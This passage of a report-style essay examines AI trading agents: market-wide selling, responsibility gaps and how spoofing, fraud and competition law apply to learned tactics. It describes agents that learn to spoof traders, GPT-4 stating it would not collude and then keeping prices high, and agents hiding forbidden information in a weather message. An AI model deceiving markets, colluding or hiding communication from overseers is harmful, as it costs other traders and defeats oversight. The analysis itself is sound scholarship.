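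Kohli measured how far the agents pushed the whole market down over five days in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% when they managed 5%, and 2.16% when they managed 15%. The agents checked every portfolio daily and traded at once. They caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as those caused by a program that had the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

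The agents' effect also depended on the speed of the crash. In a replay of the fast 2020 crash, agents with a tenth of the market deepened the fall by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of the slower 2008 crash, they made the fall slightly smaller, because they sold early and bought back before the market reached the bottom.

Using the same AI model seems an obvious reason for agents to sell together. If the views of N agents have an average correlation of ρ, they contain as much independent opinion as

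N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

separate investors. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Kohli estimates that ρ would be about 0.5 if agents used the various AI models in the same proportions as chatbot users do today, so millions of agents would have the diversity of about two investors. Yet replacing one dominant model provider with ten equal ones made almost no difference to market-wide selling. Varying the settings of the agents' selling rules reduced it by 52%. An agent's opinions mostly move money from one share to another, whereas its selling rules reduce all its holdings together.

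*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) appears to disagree, arguing that using different models would make a market safer but adding more trading agents built on the same model does not. However, it discusses a false message or corrupted data feed that affects every copy of a model at once, and Kohli also finds that different models help in that case. A false pessimistic signal lowered prices by 1.05% when sent to agents from a provider with 80% of the market, but by only 0.19% when the provider had a 10% share.

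Kohli's numbers depend heavily on assumptions about the rest of the market. The simulation has no bargain hunters who might buy when the agents sell, and no fast traders who might sell ahead of them and make the fall worse. Its agents also follow fixed rules and are not language models. Even a 1% share of the market is far more than Robinhood customers have put in their agent accounts.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, recorded how three recent language models traded, then simulated hundreds of agents that made decisions in the same way. In a simulated crash the size of the 2010 crash, 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell deepened the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%, although nobody had attacked or misled them. The result applies to models that sell when prices fall, which not every model will do.

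The studies seem to disagree about whether AI increases herding because they measure different things. Hansen and Lee count an agent as herding only if it ignores its own information to follow others. By that definition, the ten agents in the threshold example do not herd, because each follows its own selling rule. Hansen and Lee also drew each agent's signal separately. If all the agents had received the same signal from one news feed and acted on it, they would have traded in the same direction. AI agents could therefore copy one another less than people do and still sell together more often.

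The type of agent matters too. In the study by Anand and colleagues, learning from losses made Q-learning investors leave together, while language models reasoned to different decisions. If a trading firm gave a language model's portfolio a fixed stop-loss rule, however, the rule might make the model sell at the same time as agents whose reasoning was quite different.

Central banks are preparing a more direct comparison. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank will have language models and rule-based programs manage portfolios in a simulated market. The aim is to find out what makes the models' and programs' decisions more or less alike. The project was still under way in June, and BIS gave no results.

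### Causation when many agents contribute

Courts usually ask whether a harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. In the threshold example, removing any one of the ten agents that sell at a 1% fall still leaves a fall of 5.5%. Suppose another investor had borrowed to buy shares and lost everything once the price was down 5%. No single agent is a but-for cause of that loss. But if the harm is the exact size of the fall, each agent caused half a percentage point of it. Whether an agent counts as a cause therefore depends on how the harm is described, just as a finding of intent can depend on how the outcomes are listed.

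The test gives stranger answers when each sale sets off the next. If the agents' thresholds run from 1% to 5.5% in steps of half a point, the price falls 6% in total. Removing the first agent stops the fall at 1%, removing the fifth stops it at 3%, and removing the last stops it at 5.5%. Under the test, the first agent is therefore responsible for 5 points of the fall, the fifth for 3 and the last for half a point. Yet all three sell the same number of shares, and the first is held most responsible only because its owner was the most cautious.

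Legal scholars have proposed a broader test, under which an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. It takes the bad news and eight sales to produce a 5% fall. Any eight of the ten agents could make those sales, and none of the eight could be left out, so all ten count as causes. American courts have reached a similar result in cases where two fires merged and destroyed property that either fire would have destroyed alone.

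The broader test also covers people nobody would want to hold liable. Someone who sold a few shares that afternoon to pay a bill contributed to the fall too. A court therefore needs another reason to single out a seller, such as an unusually large order or a program that ignored the price.

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials, called this the problem of many hands. With retail agents, each contribution could be tiny. If 10,000 of them together lower a price by 5%, each accounts on average for 0.0005 of a percentage point, which no other investor would notice.

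The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that an act with no noticeable effect can still be wrong because of the harm it does together with other people's acts. His argument is more convincing when the person knows, or should know, what the others are doing. A customer who tells an agent to sell after a 1% fall probably doesn't know how many other agents have the same instruction.

The company that supplies the agents may well know. One developer might have given all ten agents a default threshold of 1%, when spreading the defaults between 1% and 10% would have limited the fall to 1.5%. The but-for test then works again, because the developer's choice of a single default caused the other 4.5 points. If ten firms each chose 1% independently, there is no such choice to examine, and perhaps only a regulator with access to all ten firms' settings could have foreseen the danger.

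## Whether anyone is to blame

A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. A careful driver, for example, may hit a child who runs out from behind a parked van. At the fictional trading firm, other traders lost money because an agent learned to mislead them, but nobody at the firm wanted this or knew about it. Some philosophers think that as learning systems spread, they will cause more and more harm that nobody is to blame for.

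### The responsibility-gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gave this problem its name. With some additions by later philosophers, the argument goes:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers and users of a learning system lack this control and foresight over particular things it does.
3. The system itself cannot deserve blame.
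4. So nobody deserves blame for some of the harm that learning systems do.

Matthias argues that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies what it does, and an operator who uses it as specified takes responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. By then the lift has changed its own settings, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the delay. The manufacturer also could not have removed such errors in advance, because a reinforcement learner has to make mistakes to improve.

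Sparrow (2007) defends premise 3 in *Killer Robots*. Suppose an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The programmers are not to blame if they were careful and warned the army about the aircraft's limits. The officer who sent it is not to blame either, because he did not choose the target. Nor can the aircraft be responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and punishment requires something that can suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

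Sparrow accepts that an officer is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as the officer is for artillery shells that miss their target. His argument is about machines that choose for themselves in some fuller sense. A Q-learning table is closer to the artillery shell, while a language model is harder to classify.

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) applies similar reasoning to everyday machines. People who suffer harm usually want someone punished, but people deserve punishment only for intent, recklessness or gross negligence. If a machine acts in ways its makers neither intended nor expected, nobody deserves the punishment that the victims want. Even if the makers deserve a little blame, it may be far too little to match the harm, and a large team may have to share it.

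### What a deployer can foresee

Premise 2 is true of particular acts. Nobody at the fictional firm could have known that the agent would place a false bid for 5,000 shares at 10:14 on a Tuesday. But people often deserve blame for harm they could not have predicted in detail. A firm that pays its sales staff only by commission, and never checks what they tell customers, can expect them to deceive someone, even though it can't know which customer it will be.

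Matthias considers whether statistics could let a manufacturer foresee harm. A manufacturer that knows 97% of its lifts perform almost perfectly also knows roughly how often they fail. Matthias replies that this doesn't help to assign responsibility, because it is no guarantee against errors. This dismisses statistics too quickly, because a deployer that can't predict which order will cause a harmful price jump can still decide whether a month of trading is worth the risk. People make the same sort of decision about cars and medicines, and others blame them if they decide carelessly.

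Researchers have also made several kinds of market harm easier to foresee. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues published a model of spoofing in 2015, and Calvano and colleagues published experiments on pricing agents in 2020. In 2024, Hall drew public attention to the collusion that Dou, Goldstein and Ji had found among simulated speculators. A petrol retailer that installed learning software in 2017 therefore had a better excuse than one that installs it now.

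A retail customer who tells an agent to look for opportunities overnight has probably never heard of the experiments behind these warnings, but the broker that hosts the agent has little excuse for not knowing about them.

Some kinds of harm are also easier to foresee than others. Spoofing is easy to anticipate because people did it long before agents could. It is harder to anticipate that an agent will mislead traders because of a coincidence in its training data. A firm that sets a stop-loss rule may know that forced sales can deepen a crash, but it cannot see how many other firms have chosen the same threshold. The case for a responsibility gap is therefore weakest for spoofing and strongest for crashes to which many firms contribute.

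### Choosing an agent that is hard to predict

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. A commander who can't influence which target the weapon picks can still choose not to deploy it. Deployers have the same kind of control over a trading agent, because they decide whether to run it, in which markets and with how much money.

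Hall writes that managers of complex trading systems often rely on a simplified account of how a neural network behaves, because the network itself is too complicated to follow. But the same account can fit several networks that differ in subtle ways. A manager may therefore approve an agent that seems to buy cheap shares and sell expensive ones, then discover that it does something else under pressure. Hall argues that this does not excuse the manager, who chose not to use a simpler program. If the difference between the network and the simplified account causes a problem, "that difference is the manager's responsibility".

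Trading firms can choose not to let a learning system trade, even though competition may push them towards the more profitable agent. Hall describes a safer approach that firms already use, in which neural networks help to find trading signals and a more predictable program does the trading. Matthias would reply that society can't do without learning systems, because some tasks are too complex for fixed rules. That may be true of exploring Mars, but a trading firm that uses a simpler program usually just makes less money.

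Running the simpler program on the same market data can often show whether the manager's choice of the complex agent caused the harm. If the simpler program would have sold the shares without placing false bids, the choice caused the harm. If both would have sold at the same stop-loss threshold, the complexity is irrelevant and the manager should answer for the threshold instead. Simple programs can also do great harm, as the fund company's selling program did in the flash crash of 2010.

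Hall's argument convincingly explains who must take charge of the problem, but it doesn't prove that the manager deserves blame. A manager who controls the choice of agent may pick a complex one for good reasons, test it thoroughly and limit its trading, and the agent may still cause harm through bad luck.

The argument for a responsibility gap has reappeared with the latest AI agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that it is hard to blame any one person for what an agent does, because its users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over it. But complete control is too high a standard. Employers don't have it over their staff, nor do dog owners over their dogs, and whether they are to blame usually depends on whether they took the precautions available to them.

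By that standard, the people who ran the agent at the fictional firm probably deserve some blame for carelessness, though they did not intend the deception. They rewarded the agent only for profit, in a market where false orders are a well-known way to make money, and let it trade for months before anyone reviewed its orders. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also treats negligent policies for operating agents as a proper target of blame.

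### Blaming the agent itself

Another way to avoid the gap is to reject premise 3 and hold the agent responsible. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with companies. In 1987 a passenger ferry, the Herald of Free Enterprise, sank in the English Channel, killing nearly 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. If the company is an agent in its own right, it can bear responsibility that no individual bears.

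List sets three conditions for holding something responsible: it must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgements, have the information it needs to judge its choices, and control those choices. Companies can meet these conditions because they have compliance departments and ethics committees, and because outsiders can challenge their decisions and get reasons in reply. List sees no barrier in principle to software meeting them too, but in 2021 found a big gap between existing systems and moral agents.

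A Q-learning table clearly fails the first condition. Language models seem more likely to meet it, since they can discuss the rules against market manipulation at length. But in the experiments by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote that it would not collude and then set high prices. List requires an agent to respond to its moral judgements, not just state them.

People hold companies responsible even though companies can't suffer, which weakens Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer. Danaher points out, however, that people are rarely satisfied when only the company is punished, and after the 2008 financial crisis many wanted individual bankers punished as well. A fine affects a company because the company has its own money and managers who want to keep it. An agent has money only if somebody gives it some, so a fine on the agent would really be a fine on its owner. Retraining a spoofing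 agent would be worthwhile as a repair, but it wouldn't be a punishment.

Blaming software can also protect people who deserve blame. Danaher notes that companies could make robots seem more human so that the public blames the robots instead of their makers. Similarly, List worries about firms that hand risky decisions to software and then claim "the algorithm did it". He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible.

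Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too demanding, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva adds that agreements to transfer responsibility work only if independent principles already justify holding the group responsible. This seems right for trading firms. If a firm ought to answer for its agent, that duty comes from its decision to run the agent, though a signed agreement makes the duty clearer.

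*What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) replies to Sparrow more bluntly. It argues that a machine either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't, and that if it isn't, the people in the causal chain are responsible. Sparrow answers that some agents fall in between. Child soldiers make real choices but are too young to be fully responsible for them, and their commanders don't fully control them. The comparison arguably helps Sparrow's critics, since most people blame a commander who arms children, and blame the commander more if the children kill civilians.

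### Whether a gap would be a problem

Some philosophers doubt that a gap exists or that it would matter much. Daniel Tigard denies that learning systems create one, because people hold each other responsible in flexible ways, which include asking for explanations and demanding change as well as blaming. Peter Königs asks defenders of the argument to explain when a gap arises and why it would be bad. If everyone involved behaved well, nobody has escaped deserved blame. Danaher concedes this, but worries more that angry people will find a scapegoat or lose faith in the law.

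People already accept some harm without blaming anyone. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm and loses it in a hole. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the loss. In a market, though, the loss usually falls on strangers who had no part in the decision to run the agent. Danaher later argued that some responsibility gaps could be welcome, because a machine could spare people the burden of tragic choices in which every option wrongs somebody. Trading firms rarely face such choices, since they can normally decline to trade.

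In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that both sides define the problem too narrowly. They divide it into four gaps, which the table applies to financial markets.

| Gap | What is missing | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Nobody could have predicted or prevented an agent's false orders |
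| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to others | A fund manager cannot tell a client why the agent sold |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A regulator cannot explain why a supplier's AI ignored suspicious trades |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers test whether an agent makes money but not whether it misleads anyone |

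Closing one gap can leave the others open. An insurance fund might pay every trader who lost money to false orders while the engineers keep training agents the same way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also give reasons to care about the first gap. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less incentive to make systems safe, and victims are less likely to be compensated. Königs could answer that other rules can provide both the incentive and the money, but this is persuasive only if somebody adopts such rules.

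### What a deployer may owe without deserving blame

A deployer may owe an explanation, compensation, and a serious effort to stop the harm from happening again. Separating these obligations from blame makes much of the argument easier to resolve.

A more careful version of the fictional firm trains its agent in a simulator where other traders react to orders, penalises the agent for misleading them, and reviews its live orders every day. The agent then finds a trick that nobody anticipated. It places orders in an index fund to move the quotes of one share that the fund holds, trades the share, and cancels the orders. The firm notices at the end of the day and stops the agent, but other traders have already lost $40,000 to it.

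Nobody at this firm seems to deserve blame. Yet the traders who lost money can reasonably ask what the agent's objective was, how the firm tested it and why the tests didn't catch the trick. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call this duty to answer strict moral answerability, "strict" because it doesn't depend on fault. They distinguish answering with a justification, which shows that the action wasn't wrong, from answering with an excuse, which admits the wrong but shows that blame would be unfair. The firm can't justify misleading other traders, but it has an excuse because it was careful.

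The philosopher David Shoemaker objects to making people answer for a harm they could not have foreseen, because they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. Baum and colleagues reply that these people had an earlier opportunity, when they could have taken precautions against that type of harm. A firm that sets an agent's reward and limits has this opportunity even if it can't predict any of the agent's orders.

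This reply works only where someone already had a duty to guard against the harm. Trading firms plainly have a duty not to mislead other traders, but it is less clear that the owner of a small portfolio has a duty not to deepen a crash by selling. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person who supervises one or more agents, and leave out institutions and interacting agents. Extending it to a firm seems reasonable, since particular people there chose the objective and can explain it. It would be much harder to extend it to a crash caused by hundreds of firms.

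Several parties may owe an explanation for the same harm. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become too diffuse to be effective. Baum and colleagues deny that responsibility has to shrink as more people share it. The developer can owe a full account of how it trained the agent even if the deployer also owes a full account of how it used the agent. But the parties have to divide the compensation, because the victims' total loss was $40,000.

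People can owe compensation even when they did nothing wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker who breaks into a stranger's cabin to survive a blizzard and burns the furniture to keep warm. Nobody would blame the hiker, but most people think the hiker should pay for the furniture. The careful firm was trying to make a profit rather than to survive, so its defence is weaker than the hiker's, and it should at least return the $40,000. Danaher agrees that gaps in compensation are easier to close than gaps in blame, because a society can require payment from people who were not at fault or set up an insurance fund.

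The firm also has a duty to prevent a recurrence, whether or not it was at fault the first time. Once it knows about the trick, it has to change the reward or limits before running the agent again. If it restarts the agent unchanged, any further losses are its fault in the ordinary sense.

### Who should bear the losses

One reason to make the deployer pay for the harm is that the deployer keeps the gains. Suppose an agent earns its deployer $10,000 in 99 months out of 100, and in the remaining month costs strangers $2 million. On average it earns $9,900 a month and costs strangers $20,000. The deployer has a reason to run it unless the deployer has to pay for those losses. Making the deployer pay is also fair, since the strangers never agreed to take the risk and had no share in the profit.

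List's article contains a hint of this principle in a footnote. A reviewer had suggested that deployers could be responsible for agents that advance their purposes, much as employers are for employees, even if the agents are not moral agents. List acknowledges the idea but does not develop it.

How well the principle works depends on the harm. In spoofing, the agent's gain is roughly what other traders lose, so the deployer can repay them by giving up the gain. When agents raise prices, buyers lose more than sellers gain. Suppose a product costs $10 to supply and 100 people buy it at that price. If agents raise the price to $12 and 90 people still buy it, the sellers gain the $180 that those buyers lose. The other ten go without a product that they valued at more than $10. If they valued it at $11 on average, they lose another $10 in total, which no seller receives.

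In a crash, there may be no gain to give up. The ten agents that sold after a 1% fall, for example, lost money for their owners. The principle then has to mean that people who take a risk in the hope of profit should bear the losses it causes, even if they make no profit.

Benefit alone is not enough to make someone responsible, however. If two petrol stations use agents that learn to keep prices high, a third station without an agent may raise its price too and earn more. Pension savers with shares in these companies also gain a little, but neither they nor the third station chose to run the agents. The principle that those who benefit should be responsible is most convincing when the party that expected to profit also decided to run the agent and could have limited the risk.

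### Blaming the nearest person

People looking for someone to blame often settle on whoever was closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with little control over an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the reputation of the system and its makers.

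Human supervisors of trading agents could easily be blamed for harm they had little chance of preventing. Suppose a junior trader watches an agent that places 20,000 orders in an eight-hour day. Even at ten seconds an order without a break, the trader could check only 2,880 of them, or about 14%. If the agent spoofs and the firm says that a human was in charge, it blames the trader for failing at a job nobody could have done. The person who chose the agent's reward and decided that one supervisor was enough had more control than the trader.

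Blaming the most senior person can be unfair too. Danaher considers a rule modelled on military command, which would make senior managers answerable for any autonomous machine their company releases. The rule would give them a reason to be cautious, and they would know about it in advance. But after the Second World War, an American military tribunal sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for his troops' crimes, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. Many people think the verdict was unjust. The rule for managers might also discourage companies from releasing useful machines, and it would be hard to apply to loose networks of developers with no one in command.

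Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous machine does, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A head of trading who signed such a commitment could not later object to answering for the agent or losing a bonus over it. But signing would not make that person guilty of a deception by the agent that they could not have prevented. The commitment would carry little weight if it came from a junior trader who had to sign to keep the job, or from anyone without the power to switch the agent off.

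## Market offences that depend on a state of mind

Blame comes in degrees, but a court must decide whether someone committed a particular offence. For most market offences, the prosecutor or regulator must prove a state of mind, called the mental element, as well as the conduct. Because the mental element varies, the false orders at the fictional trading firm could lead to a fine in Amsterdam but no spoofing charge in Chicago.

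### American rules on deception

The American ban on spoofing is part of the Commodity Exchange Act, which covers futures. It prohibits "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The trader must have this intent when placing the order, so cancelling after a change of mind is not spoofing. The prosecutor does not have to show that the trader manipulated the market. The CFTC, which regulates futures, said in 2013 guidance that recklessness is not enough.

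*USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017), an appeal judgment, contrasts spoofing with stop-loss orders and with fill-or-kill orders, which lapse unless the whole order is filled at once. A trader who places either kind of order wants the trade if the condition is met, whereas a spoofer never wants anyone to fill the large order.

Securities fraud has a broader mental element. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the SEC's Rule 10b-5 require scienter, which the Supreme Court defined in 1976 as an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Carelessness is not enough. The Court has not decided whether recklessness is enough, but federal appeals courts accept an extreme form of it, in which the danger was so obvious that the defendant must have been aware of it.

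The CFTC's Rule 180.1, adopted in 2011 and modelled on Rule 10b-5, bans deceptive schemes in futures, swaps and commodities. Its text covers anyone who acts "intentionally or recklessly", so a false order that falls outside the spoofing ban for lack of intent can still break the rule.

Prosecutors can also charge spoofing as criminal fraud, which requires fraudulent intent. Three former JPMorgan traders argued that their false orders did not misrepresent any "essential element of the bargain", because anyone who traded with them got the agreed contract at the agreed price. An appeals court rejected this argument in August 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*.

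### The European rule on false signals

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines manipulation by its effect, so the regulator does not have to prove what anyone intended. An order counts as manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, or if it holds the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The article mentions algorithmic trading and the cancellation of orders, and under an annex, regulators must consider how far orders changed the visible order book before the trader withdrew them.

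A trader can defend an order by showing a legitimate reason for it, but the order must also conform to a market practice that the national regulator has formally accepted, and regulators have accepted very few. Fault still affects the penalty, because regulators must consider the degree of responsibility when setting it.

Parts of Article 12 do include a mental element. Someone who spreads false information about a share commits manipulation only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading. This test would matter for an agent like Byrd's, which traded and posted on social media. A deployer who connected an inaccurate language model to a public feed would struggle to argue that false posts were unforeseeable.

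A separate 2014 directive requires the member states it binds to make manipulation a criminal offence, at least when it is serious and intentional. A firm can therefore receive an administrative fine for the same learned tactic without anyone there facing prison.

### Agreement between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. A plaintiff has to prove an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Rivals who watch each other and independently keep their prices high have not made an agreement. In criminal cases, prosecutors must also prove intent.

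This gap exists for a practical reason. The two petrol stations in the earlier example keep their prices high because each expects the other to match a cut. To stop them, a judge would have to order each manager to set prices as if the other station would never respond, and nobody can run a business that way.

EU law also covers a looser form of cooperation, the concerted practice. In 1972 the European Court of Justice described it as coordination between firms that "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". Firms may adapt to what they see their rivals doing, but they may not use direct or indirect contact to remove uncertainty about future conduct.

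In *Eturas* (2016), the contact came through software. The operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent agencies a message about a 3% cap on online discounts, then built the cap into the system. The court held that an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. Sending the message was not enough by itself to prove that an agency had read it. The presumption helps regulators, but it still depends on what the agency knew.

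### Two programs with people behind them

In August 2011 the futures trader Michael Coscia began using two programs he had commissioned. In one series of copper trades, one of them offered five contracts at slightly above the market price. It then placed large buy orders at rising prices, which made demand look strong, and sold the five contracts. Next it placed orders to sell 184 contracts, bought five back once the price dropped, and cancelled the large orders. All this took about two-thirds of a second. Over roughly ten weeks, the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

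Coscia argued that the orders were real, since anyone could have traded with them and some people did. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. But the programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" and "pump" the market. Park's code cancelled the large orders after a few milliseconds, when anyone filled part of one, or when the small order had gone through. A large order therefore had almost no chance of trading in full.

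The trading records fitted Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of the large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. The jury convicted Coscia of spoofing and fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. Ripple held that no single piece of evidence necessarily proved intent, but that the jury could infer it from the evidence as a whole.

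*Quoine v B2C2* was a Singapore contract dispute over cryptocurrency trades at about 250 times the going rate. A contract can fail if one side made a serious mistake and the other knew it. Both sides had traded by program, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority chose the programmer's, and also asked whether the programmer was trying to profit from such a mistake. Because the case was about contracts, its rule does not automatically apply to manipulation.

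The trial judge considered only what the programmer knew when the code was written. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* explains that the appeal judges also considered what the programmer knew later, up to the moment of the contract. This change matters for learning agents because people often discover what an agent does only after deploying it.

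Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades. That test doesn't require finding out what the programmer believed. It works well for an absurd price, which anyone would recognise as a mistake, but less well for a cancelled order, which may look normal.

### When nobody designed the tactic

Suppose prosecutors charge the fictional trading firm with spoofing. Its records might look just like Coscia's, with large orders that almost never trade and small ones that often do. But its developer would testify that the firm had asked only for profit. In Coscia's case, the pattern was evidence of his intent because he had ordered a program that would produce it. When an agent learns the strategy itself, the same pattern is evidence of how the agent behaves but doesn't establish whether anyone intended that behaviour.

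The reasoning in *Quoine* has a similar problem. It applies to deterministic programs, which Clifford Chance's *Singapore Court of Appeal Allows Claims Against Cryptocurrency Exchange* (2020) defines as programs that always produce the same output from the same input and cannot develop their own responses. A Q-learning agent that has finished training and no longer explores meets only the first half of this definition. It always takes the same action in the same state, but its programmer did not choose that action. The programmer would therefore clearly have known nothing about the tactic, but that finding would be of little help in assessing the trades.

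Prosecutors could try to find the intent in the agent instead, but the spoofing ban applies to a "person", so the agent's intent would at most be evidence against the firm. They would also have to show that the agent intended to cancel when it placed the bid. An agent that selects "place a large bid, sell, cancel the bid" as a single action commits to cancelling at the start, but one that chooses a step at a time may have no representation of the cancellation when it places the bid.

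An investigator could copy the agent as it was when it placed the bid and run it forward 10,000 times under different market conditions. If it withdrew the bid in 9,990 runs, including those where the shares would have been a bargain, the order was never a serious attempt to buy. A legitimate dealer's program would leave its bid open in some of those runs. This test shows functional intent to cancel, though no court has had to decide whether that satisfies the statute.

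Prosecutors can more easily prove intent from what the firm's managers learn later. If the managers keep the agent running after the compliance officer's report, they have oblique intention. In the United States, the defence might still argue that knowing about the cancellations is different from intending them, because the spoofing ban requires specific intent. But a jury would probably doubt a manager who knew what the agent was doing and kept the profits, yet claimed not to have intended the cancellations.

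Firms could protect themselves by never checking what their agents do. American courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge only if a person believed the fact was highly probable and took steps to avoid confirming it. Someone who never thought about spoofing doesn't meet that standard. Large firms may also be protected because no single employee knows enough to have the required state of mind. A developer may know that the agent is rewarded only for profit, while a compliance officer knows how often it cancels orders. Judges disagree about whether they can combine what different employees knew to establish a company's scienter.

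A 2026 article by lawyers at Ropes & Gray, *AI and Financial Markets: Some Challenges and Strategies*, examines this problem under section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute. It identifies proving intent as a key difficulty when algorithms develop manipulative patterns autonomously, and advises firms to document what users intend and audit what their algorithms do. A written instruction to trade lawfully is useful evidence of its writer's intent. But a firm whose audit finds false orders can no longer claim ignorance, so a firm that audits has to be ready to act on the results.

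Recklessness is the best standard for dealing with firms that prefer not to know the risks. A regulator could plausibly call the fictional firm reckless under Rule 180.1, because it ignored a danger that regulators and industry bodies have described in print. The more careful version of the firm would not be reckless, even though its agent cost other traders $40,000. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from pleading that an AI caused the harm autonomously, would not change this, because the plaintiff still has to prove the mental element.

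### The rules applied to learned harm

The table assumes that an agent learned the tactic and that nobody at the firm asked for it.

| Rule | Mental element | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US spoofing ban | Intent, on placing an order, to cancel it | No offence while nobody knows; a much stronger case if managers find out and carry on |
| Rule 10b-5 and Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | Possible liability if the firm ignored an obvious danger |
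| EU Article 12, false signals from orders | None | Breach, even if the firm was careful |
| EU criminal rules | Intent | No offence while nobody knows |
| Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreement | No breach if pricing agents learn separately |
| EU ban on concerted practices | Knowing cooperation through some contact | No breach without contact |

The two systems differ most sharply on learned spoofing. Article 12 applies to the agent's large bid because it misled other traders about demand, whether the agent profited from misleading them or learned the behaviour from a coincidence in its training data. American law might treat the second agent more leniently in practice, since the coincidence would have been harder for a firm to foresee.

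American and European law mostly reach the same result on pricing agents. If two petrol stations separately deployed agents like those that Calvano and colleagues trained, neither manager would have agreed to anything. Even a manager who had read the research and hoped for high prices would probably not be liable if they kept that hope private. The legal position changes if a supplier tells both stations that its agents will stop undercutting each other once both sign up, because accepting that offer looks like joining a common scheme.

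Agents that exchange messages present a harder problem. CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the British competition authority, mentions an experiment in which agents that were told not to share sensitive information hid it in an innocuous message about the weather. Competition law prohibits this kind of contact between people. Companies are normally responsible for what their employees tell competitors, even if senior managers don't know about it. Courts would have to decide whether the same is true of software.

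Synchronised selling is the least likely of the three harms to be an offence. The ten agents that sold after a 1% fall placed genuine sell orders, which gave a true signal about supply. One could argue under Article 12 that together they pushed the price to an abnormal level, but no single agent held it there. American law also bans trading with intentional or reckless disregard for orderly execution, but only during the closing period of a futures market, and the crash on 6 May 2010 happened earlier, in mid-afternoon. Sarao's guilty plea concerned orders he had meant to cancel, whereas the fund company wanted to sell its 75,000 contracts.

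### Pricing software that competitors share

Most current cases about algorithmic pricing involve several firms using the same software. These cases are easier for the authorities than cases about separately trained agents, because people signed contracts and handed over data.

In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential information about their leases, which it used to recommend rents to their competitors. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage would no longer use competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and would train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. In separate lawsuits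 by tenants, landlords agreed to pay more than $141 million.

The settlement restricts what the software can learn from, which goes further than punishing people for agreeing. But it would not prevent two agents from learning to keep prices high using only public prices. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had each licensed pricing software from the same company. It held that the licences did not restrain competition between the hotels for guests, so sharing a supplier was not enough for liability.

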